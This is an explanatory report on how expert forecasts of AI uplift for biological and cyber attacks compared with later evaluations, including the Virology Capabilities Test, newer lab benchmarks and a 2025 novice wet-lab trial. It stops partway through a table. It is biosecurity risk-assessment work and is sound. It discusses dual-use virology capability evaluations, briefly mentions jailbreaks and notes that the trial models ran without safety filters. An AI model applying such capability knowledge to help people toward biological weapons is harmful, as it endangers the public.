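# How expert estimates of AI help with biological and cyber attacks compared with later trials, benchmarks and misuse

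## Elicited estimates of attack steps and how to check them

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates where data are lacking. Risk analysts in the nuclear power industry use it, as do medical researchers planning trials for rare diseases. In recent years researchers have asked biologists, security specialists and forecasters which steps of a biological or cyber attack defeat most people who try them, and how much a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, would help. Several AI companies test their models for abilities that an attacker could use, but a test score does not give the chance of an attack, so experts' estimates are used to fill that gap. Some of these estimates are now old enough to compare with experiments and records of misuse.

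### Why researchers ask instead of testing

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people build weapons by giving a model to some participants, withholding it from others, and comparing who succeeds. Studying AI help with weapons development, or publishing the results, might unintentionally violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, but performance on these does not always predict performance on the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats this problem as unavoidable in this kind of work.

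Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each one tests only the models available at the time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give this as a reason for relying on cheaper evidence, which experts then translate into estimates of risk. Past biological attacks provide little evidence because there have been very few.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, found that estimating the time and money an attacker needs for each phase of a cyber attack is partly a matter of judgment, even though attacks are common and security firms keep detailed accounts of them. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google how many days of work and how much money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase of well-known past attacks without AI tools.

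A typical elicitation follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them in private, and then a facilitator combines the results. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in rounds and see one another's estimates. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) sets out four questions for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values.

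### Chains and bottlenecks

Most of these exercises split an attack into steps and collect an estimate for each, because multiplying the chances of completing each step gives the chance of completing the whole attack. In an invented example, if an attacker has a 0.9 chance of completing the first step, a 0.8 chance of then completing the second, and a 0.1 chance of then completing the third, the chance of completing all three is 0.072.

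| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.2% |
| Step 1 becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.0% |
| Step 3 doubles | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.4% |

A perfect tutor for the first step adds less than one percentage point to the chance of completing all the steps. A mediocre tutor for the third step, who still leaves four in five people failing it, doubles that chance. The third step is the bottleneck, meaning the step whose low chance of success most limits the overall chance. It also has the most room to improve, because its chance of success could in principle rise tenfold, while the first step's could rise by at most a ninth.

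By the same arithmetic, an error of a given size matters most at the least likely step. If the true chance at the third step is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the chance that the whole attack succeeds falls from 7.2% to about 1.4%. Lowering the first step by the same eight percentage points reduces it only to about 6.6%. An expert who picks the wrong step as the bottleneck will also misjudge AI's effect, and may mistake impressive help with an easy step for a large change in risk.

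Multiplying the chances works only if each one is conditional on having passed the earlier steps. Suppose instead that 0.1 is the share of everyone who starts who could do the third step, and that all of those people could also do the first two. Then 10% complete the chain, not 7.2%. A chain of pass-or-fail steps also misses how well each step is done. Reconnaissance, for example, can hardly fail outright, but its quality affects later steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own models.

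An attack need not have a single bottleneck. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts. Many of them thought that no one technical step would block every attempt to cause an epidemic, and that removing any one step would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. On this view, AI help matters most when it weakens several barriers together, because the gains multiply.

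Rodriguez and colleagues define "bottleneck" differently, as any phase that takes at least 10% of the attacker's estimated resources. A phase can take many resources and still be almost sure to succeed, so ranking phases by resources may give a different order from ranking them by chance of success.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The baseline success rate is the share of people who complete a task without AI. Researchers need it to calculate uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the other resources they would have had. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an early exercise, in which small groups of students used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, for lacking a comparison group with only the internet. A later study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, included such a group, and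 the plans of groups with AI did not score significantly higher. Uplift trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give the cleanest comparison.

Uplift can be measured as a difference (percentage points gained) or a ratio (how many times the baseline), and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Righetti estimates how hypothetical future AI systems that coach people through laboratory work would change the share of people who could make a virus. The share rises from about 20% to 40% among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. The doctorate holders gain the most in percentage points but the least as a ratio, since their rate only doubles while the other two rise about tenfold.

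An expert can be right about how many percentage points AI adds to a success rate but wrong about the relative increase, or the reverse. Suppose an expert forecasts that AI will raise the rate from 5% to 10%. If it actually rises from 20% to 25%, the expert was right about the five-point increase but predicted a doubling when the rate rose by only a quarter. If it rises from 20% to 40%, the expert was right about the doubling, but the increase was 20 points, four times the forecast.

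Published results are often given as ratios. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes ratios of 1.70, 2.53 and 4.16 from earlier studies. The 4.16 figure is for novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, not laboratory work. A fourfold gain could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% or from 20% to 80%, and the ratio alone does not show which. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that estimates from written tests and from laboratory work should not be compared directly. It adds that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement for them could matter more.

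### Four judgments in one forecast

A prediction such as "AI will make biological attacks much more likely by 2030" runs together four judgments:

- when a model will gain some ability;
- how hard the step is for people without AI;
- how far the ability helps a person who tries the step;
- how much harm follows if the attack succeeds.

Estimating how much AI helps with an attack draws on different kinds of knowledge. A virologist, for example, may know a lot about how often experiments fail but have no particular insight into how fast language models improve.

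Researchers can separate the question of when an AI capability will arrive from the question of its effects by using a conditional forecast, which estimates one event on the assumption that another has happened. Murray and colleagues ask security experts to suppose that a given test problem is the hardest one a model can solve, and then to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model completes a given attack step, so the experts don't have to guess when such a model will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, also uses conditional forecasts. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The institute asked separately when AI would reach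 that level, so an expert could be wrong about the date and right about the risk, or the reverse.

Righetti's model also estimates harm separately. It assumes that about one attack in five causes an epidemic, which could kill some 2.5 million people, and it uses the same two figures with and without AI. In the model, AI still raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, because more people can make a virus and more of them try. A laboratory trial could show that the assumed gain in skill was wrong, but it would not change the estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

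Experts' estimates of unaided success and of AI's effect should be kept separate because errors in them can cancel out. For example, an expert might think that 10% of novices can do a task unaided and that AI will double the figure. If a trial then finds that 20% succeed both with and without AI, the expert's forecast for the AI group was correct, but the expert underestimated unaided success and credited AI with help it did not give. Jiang and colleagues recommend asking about a trial's two groups separately when experts have experience of both. They add that people tend to anchor one answer on the other, so the two are not independent.

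### What makes a check fair

Experts have to give their estimates before the outcome is known. Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to register an elicitation publicly in advance, and Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts of a laboratory trial before its results were in. Agreement among experts is weaker support for an estimate. Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a security expert for review. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was reading critically. But such a review compares one opinion with another, and reviewers who start from a finished set of numbers may shift their own judgments towards it.

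The estimate and the outcome must also concern the same task, the same sort of people and the same kind of AI model. This condition is easy to violate, for example by checking a forecast of what novices can do with a model's help against the model's own exam score. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that multiple-choice tests of textbook biology don't clearly show whether a model could coach someone through real laboratory work. One possible safeguard, from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, is to require that a stand-in task predict performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in results, before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about dissimilar ones.

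An estimate can be checked only against an outcome that could prove it wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had the internet alone. The study was too small to give a statistically significant result, so it could not show whether a forecast of a moderate benefit was right. Low completion rates can also be a problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they limited what even a trial with 153 participants could detect.

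Estimates of rare disasters are even harder to check. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a year without one is 99.7%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 98.5%. One year without an epidemic is therefore almost no evidence for either estimate over the other, and it would take many decades without one to show which was better. Checks are practical mainly for the earlier judgments, about abilities, baselines and uplift, and much less so for the final figure that policymakers care about most.

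### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the estimate minus the outcome. An estimate of 12% against a result of 7% has a signed error of plus five points. If most errors in a group have the same sign, the group tends to overestimate or underestimate. The average error can be zero even when individual estimates are far off, as with errors of plus ten and minus ten points. The ratio of estimate to outcome is also useful for small percentages, because five extra points is a small change to a rate of 60% but raises a rate of 7% by about 70%.

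Interval coverage is the share of experts' ranges that contain the true value. About nine in ten of their 90% confidence ranges should contain it. This is one form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Vague ranges can score well on coverage alone, because a forecaster who always gives a range from minus infinity to infinity achieves perfect coverage, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes.

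The interval score addresses this by penalizing both width and misses. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains the version that researchers used for COVID-19 forecasts. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, the score is the width *u* − *l* plus 2/α times the distance by which *y* falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each percentage point outside adds ten to the score. Suppose the true success rate is 6%. A range of 10% to 30% scores 60, with 20 for width and 40 for missing by four points. A range of 2% to 40% scores 38 and a range of 4% to 14% scores 10, all for width, because both contain the true rate.

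Many surveys ask for quantiles instead. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The penalty for each point of error is nine times as large when the outcome lands above this value as when it lands below. This makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Analysts can average the penalties over several quantiles to get one score for the whole forecast, then divide it into parts for width, guessing too high and guessing too low.

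None of these scores can make up for having few outcomes. When thirty experts forecast the same trial, their errors all depend on one result. If chance lowers that result, all thirty forecasts will look too high.

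## Forecasts of when AI would match virologists at troubleshooting

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents predicted, among other things, when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting, which means working out why a virology experiment failed and how to fix it. The median respondent expected this to happen only after 2030. OpenAI's model o3 had done it by April 2025.

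An error of five years or more could come from misjudging what models could already do, how fast they were improving, or how well virologists do on the test. How much to trust the same forecasters' estimates of risk depends on which of these they misjudged.

### Who answered and what the institute asked

The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. About the same share reported expertise in wet-lab biology, meaning hands-on work with cells, DNA and other biological materials, and most of those also knew biosecurity. The superforecasters had built their track records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Many panelists therefore knew how experiments go wrong, but the institute recruited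 for expertise in biology, biosecurity and forecasting, not machine learning.

Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute also asked them to estimate this risk in thirteen scenarios, each supposing that a result in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI had reached a particular level. Some scenarios concerned written tests, such as AI matching the top team of virologists or doing well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Others concerned what people could do with AI's help, such as 10% or 50% of non-experts being able to synthesize live influenza virus. Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

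Respondents could not consult model scores on the troubleshooting test, because the first were not published until April 2025. According to TIME, they did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, was testing AI systems for the same ability.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both US nonprofits, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. They developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Many questions come from practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include an image. The writers aimed for problems whose answers are hard to find with a search engine. SecureBio lists virus isolation, genetic manipulation and tissue culture among the topics. The test focuses on virology methods that could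 be used for research or misuse, and leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

To get a question right, a person or model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible combinations of true and false, so a random guesser would be right about 3% of the time. A virologist who judges four of the five correctly gets no credit, so someone can score low and still know a good deal about the subject.

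Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, even though they could use the internet. The virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they received. The AI model o3 scored 43.8%.

These two averages are not quite comparable, because each virologist answered a different set of questions and some sets were probably harder than others. The researchers therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited this result in an October update, but called the wider evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested".

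### The comparison with teams

The survey's condition compared AI with the best of five teams, so outscoring most individual virologists was not enough to meet it. People working together can catch one another's mistakes, which helps on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, supported a comparison between AI and a group of experts working together to put model scores in context.

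*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, explains that the researchers checked this threshold because the median expert had predicted a fivefold rise in risk if AI reached it. They found that o3 already matched the top team. The institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on the long-form questions about biological threats.

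The date warrants some caution. SecureBio helped create the test and run the comparison, and one of its scientists co-authored the survey. Five teams are also a small sample, and another five might have included a stronger one. The institute's summary describes AI as both "matching" and "outperforming" the top team, a difference that could matter if the scores were close.

But none of this could explain a five-year error. In SecureBio's tests in April and June 2026, OpenAI models scored eight to ten points higher than o3. If the best team had scored several points higher, AI would probably have passed it about a year later, still well before 2030.

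### Why the forecasts were so late

Publicly available models were already outscoring many virologists when the survey began. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, outscored 53% of the virologists. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, outscored about 89%. Someone who knew those two figures in January 2025 would probably not have expected the best team to stay ahead until 2030. Respondents had not seen the figures, so they did not ignore this evidence when making their forecasts.

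Out-of-date information explains only part of the error. A respondent who was right about the pace of progress and the difficulty of the test, but pictured AI as it was a year earlier, would make a forecast about a year too late. A respondent who was still thinking of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, would be about two years late. To be five years late, a respondent must also have underestimated the pace of progress or overestimated the virologists' score.

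Public test results showed how quickly models were improving at biology. Ho and Berg collected results from widely used multiple-choice biology tests and found that models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. On one test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for experts. A respondent who had followed such results had reason to expect models to overtake experts quickly on the next test as well.

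Respondents also had good reason to expect this test to be harder for models than earlier ones. The earlier tests mostly cover published knowledge, while troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing. It was reasonable to guess that a system trained largely on text would lack it. o3's score suggests that models can work out a good deal of it anyway, or at least the part that a written question can test. Respondents who reasoned this way were mistaken about what models could learn, rather than slow to take in evidence.

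The respondents may also have misjudged the test rather than the models. A forecast of when AI will match a team depends on what the team will score, and specialists averaged 22.1% in their own fields, which is lower than many people would guess. A respondent who expected the best team to score 60% could have predicted o3's 43.8% exactly and still concluded that AI was years behind. No model SecureBio had tested by June 2026 reached 60%, so that respondent's mistake would have been about the human baseline. Asking respondents what score they expected from the top team would have distinguished this error from an error about AI.

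The superforecasters also expected the ability to take until about 2030, although they had no professional stake in virology and had shown in tournaments that they could revise their views when new evidence came in. Professional pride is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A lack of information common to both groups, such as scores from this test for models or people, fits the forecasts better.

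One early result does not prove that any individual was badly calibrated. Someone whose median date is 2031 can still give a 10% chance to 2025. All 68 respondents were also forecasting the same event, so the result tests their forecasts only once. Models probably met a second condition early too, which also suggests the forecasts were too late, but this isn't independent evidence because both results depend on the general pace of AI.

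### Whether the 1.5% estimate now applies

Since AI has now matched the top team, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk seems to have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. TIME drew roughly this conclusion in a July 2025 headline, reporting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

For a single consistent respondent, the two figures also reveal something about how likely they thought the condition was. Let *p* be the chance they gave to AI reaching the threshold by early 2026, and *r* the risk they saw if it did not. The baseline must be the weighted average of the two cases:

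0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Because *r* cannot be below zero, *p* cannot be above 0.2. If *p* was 0.1, then *r* was about 0.17%. A person who held both estimates must therefore have thought the ability would probably not arrive by early 2026, which fits the dates most respondents gave. The published figures are group medians, which need not satisfy the equation exactly, but they support the same conclusion.

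On learning that AI had met the condition, this respondent should move to 1.5%, provided they learn nothing else that bears on the risk. That is hard to ensure, even though the institute set the imagined result in early 2026 so that respondents would not have to imagine the 2030s. A respondent who had expected the ability after 2030 might take its arrival in 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought. They would then expect far more capable systems by 2028, and some of the extra risk in their answer would come from those systems.

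An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that AI progress is ordinary, which would make the risk in 2028 0.2%, and a 10% chance that it is very fast, which would make the risk 2%. Their overall estimate is 0.38%. They also think that AI has a 10% chance of passing the test by early 2026 if progress is ordinary and a 90% chance if it is very fast. If AI passes, the two cases become equally likely and the estimate almost triples to 1.1%, although troubleshooting ability does nothing to cause epidemics in this example. If the respondent then learns that AI passed because virologists score lower than expected, most of the increase should disappear.

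A later survey offers a partial check, because its respondents answered after o3 had met the condition. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, and three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or less. Unlike the earlier question, this one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, which should, if anything, have raised the estimates. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after hearing that novices in a wet-lab trial had done no better with AI than without it.

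This is evidence against taking the 1.5% at face value, but it is not decisive. The two surveys had different panels, and some of the later respondents may not have known about o3's result or considered what it implied.

AI companies had also begun to add protections. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. TIME noted in July 2025 that no law required this screening, so at most some of these measures were in place.

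The best check would be to ask the original experts again, which the institute told TIME it planned to do. The two surveys agree fairly closely on the risk if novices succeeded in the laboratory, but much less on what a high test score would mean. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that half of the participants in a repeat of the trial completed its core tasks, the median risk estimate was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the first survey. Righetti's model also ties the increase in risk to how many more people could make a virus.

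### What a written test leaves out

AI Frontiers argues from the virology scores that the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude, because AI could give hundreds of millions of people skills that a few hundred people from top virology programs have had. Even the surveyed experts who foresaw a large effect expected the total risk to rise only fivefold. The AI Frontiers argument assumes that people using a model can troubleshoot about as well as the model's score suggests.

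Ho and Berg are more cautious. They argue that a poor score would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous. A written test does not measure physical skill, which people acquire by repeating a procedure, or show whether someone could obtain a well-equipped laboratory. Each question also describes the problem and lists the possible answers, whereas a novice whose experiment fails has to notice that something is wrong, pick out the details that matter, and describe them well enough for a model to help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices could get good answers from models, which is closer to the real situation but still involves no bench work.

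Ho and Berg nevertheless consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other common ones. In ProtocolQA, for example, the test-taker looks for errors that were artificially inserted into published laboratory procedures. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could consult the correct published version. Ho and Berg also think sceptics may put too much weight on physical skill. Some tacit knowledge is a matter of judgment, which a written question can partly test, and virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. Quite a lot of people also already have access to a laboratory.

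These objections weaken the inference from the test result to a higher risk of epidemics. An expert who said 1.5% may have assumed that an AI able to match the top team could also guide a novice through the work, which the test does not show. But the test's distance from bench work does not excuse the error in the predicted dates, because those respondents were predicting a result on the test itself.

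### Models and tests in 2026

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have continued to rise slowly. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to outscore them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model, which a limited set of organizations received in June. That is about ten points higher than o3 scored fourteen months earlier, but the best model still got nearly half of the questions wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a revised version of the test from July 2026, with 279 questions. Experts averaged 21.1% on its text-only part, so the revision does not seem to have changed the low human baseline much.

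SecureBio has also built private tests, which makes it less likely that models were trained on the questions. One covers basic molecular biology methods and another covers work with selected human pathogens. A third, World Class Bio, has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It requires free-form answers, which graders check against a list of points that must or must not appear. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio and outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

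"Every expert" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because experts often answer only part of a test. For instance, GPT-5.5 outscored all the experts on World Class Bio except one, who had answered only two questions in their field. Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined to answer more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test.

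Results on older tests of laboratory procedures depend heavily on how researchers run them. On BioLP-bench, which asks models to find the mistake in a biological protocol, experts average about 38%. AI Frontiers reports a score of 34% for OpenAI's o4-mini, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 45.1% for the same model. The two figures, published within about three months of each other, lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI had overtaken specialists.

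The question format can matter as much. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% in 2025, against 79% for experts. OpenAI also uses a version that requires written answers, on which its GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% in 2026, still below an expert baseline of 54%. Recognizing the right correction in a list is easier than proposing it, which is what a person with a failed experiment has to do.

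Models have more trouble with problems taken from real laboratory records. Benchling, which sells software to biotechnology firms, studied thousands of experiments and identified the changes scientists had made to get a procedure to work. It turned these into a test called BenchBench-Protocol. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* reports scores of 59.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 47.1% for GPT-5.6 and 45.7% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Many wrong answers sounded sensible. For example, models assumed a sample was pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, or accepted a measurement without considering how the instrument had been calibrated.

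Choosing what to do next seems even harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records a laboratory had when it made a decision, but withheld the decision itself. (This is a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, the older collection that includes ProtocolQA.) The 20 tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, and graders checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%.

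The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing to an answer or ranking options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Both of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in showing that models need better laboratory data. They also use a different specialist baseline from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which virologists sat the same kind of test as the models and mostly did badly. LabBench treats one laboratory's decisions as the standard, though other biologists with the same records might have chosen differently. A score of 41% therefore shows that agents often depart from that laboratory's judgment, but not how far they trail a typical specialist. Consistent with these results,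 SecureBio's scientists worked directly with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help, but that its limits in judgment still made human input necessary.

Reilly and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked the relevant knowledge. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and Astra then got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the experiment that the laboratory chose, but had ranked it second. The added sentence told Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and it met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. An experienced biologist could supply that sentence without much thought, but a novice who depends on the model for judgment may not know that anything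 is missing.

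## Forecasts of the 2025 wet-lab trial and its result

In the summer of 2025 a research nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt some of the work involved in making a virus. About half of them could use AI models, including o3, which had matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test a few months earlier. About 5% of the people with AI finished the three main tasks, compared with 7% of those without it. Before the results were in, the median predictions of 77 forecasters were 27% with AI and 12% without.

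The models already existed when the forecasters answered, so the forecasters did not have to predict when AI would gain new abilities. They could still misjudge how hard the work is for novices and how much AI helps them.

### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and the team paid them by the hour.

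The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and then-current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. The internet-only group's computers blocked AI sites and AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

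The three core tasks were:

- cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing over several rounds;
- molecular cloning, which meant assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids;
- virus production, which meant getting cells to make a harmless virus.

The trial also included two simpler measurement exercises. The team gave participants a goal for each task but no procedure, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The team preregistered success at all three core tasks as the main outcome.

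Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the scientists assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. Participants unavoidably knew whether they had used it themselves.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum.

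### The result

Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters, or with AI more than doubling it.

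Dropouts do not explain the low success rates. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but the rates were still only five of 64 and four of 64 among those who attended almost every session.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few people finishing, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. To get a steadier estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in participants' skill. The AI group had done better on four of the five. The model estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35, and 1.42 times as likely to complete a "typical" task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

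The pooled estimates deserve some weight, because nine completions are very little evidence and the individual tasks provide many more successes. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also assumes that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on the others, including the two outside the core sequence. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but both no benefit and a doubling remain possible.

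### Forecasts against results

Parry and colleagues asked their panel of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
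| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists.

The overall forecast of 12% for unaided novices implied that about nine of the 76 people in the internet group would finish, and five did. If each person's true chance had been 12%, five or fewer would finish in about one trial in ten, so the result is only weak evidence against that forecast. The 27% forecast for people with AI implied that about 21 of 77 would finish, and four did. If each person's true chance had been 27%, four or fewer would finish in about one trial in a million. Even the superforecasters' 16% implied about 12 successes, and four or fewer would then happen in only about one trial in 300.

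The full panel's forecast for the AI group was 21.8 points too high. Of those points, 5.4 came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI, and 16.4 came from overestimating how much AI would add.

The two groups with published medians erred for different reasons. The superforecasters were only 1.4 points too high on unaided novices, so nearly all of their 10.8-point error for the AI group came from their estimate of AI's effect. The virologists were 34.8 points too high for the AI group, and two-thirds of that error came from expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI, although beginners' laboratory work is the subject they might have been expected to judge best.

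These splits use the measured effect of −1.4 points, which is only an estimate. If the pooled ratio of 1.32 is closer to the truth, AI adds about two points to a baseline of 6.6%, and the panel's error about AI's effect shrinks from about 16 points to 13, but the pattern stays the same.

### Why the forecast ratios survive

All three forecast differences in the table lie above the trial's 95% interval for the difference between the groups, which runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. But the three forecast ratios lie inside the trial's interval for the ratio, which extends to 2.62.

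This happens because a ratio of two small numbers is very uncertain. Suppose the true success rates were 3.5% without AI and 8% with it, a ratio of about 2.3. We would expect about three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group. Getting five in the internet group and four in the AI group would be unlikely but not extraordinary. The true difference would be only 4.5 percentage points, well inside the interval.

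The trial is therefore compatible with the forecast that mid-2025 AI would double a novice's small chance of finishing, but it refutes the forecast that AI would enable another 15 in every 100 novices to finish. An error in the second forecast matters more for a risk estimate that multiplies the number of would-be attackers by the share who succeed, because that forecast concerns how many additional people could do the work.

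The virologists' percentages were the furthest off, but their implied ratio of 1.33 is almost identical to the pooled estimate of 1.32. They expected AI to add slightly more percentage points than the superforecasters did, but their ratio was lower because their baseline was so high. The close match is therefore probably not a sign that they understood AI's usefulness better than the others.

There is another reason for caution about these ratios. Dividing one group median by another does not give the ratio that the median forecaster had in mind. Take three invented forecasters:

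| Forecaster | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 27% | 5.4 |
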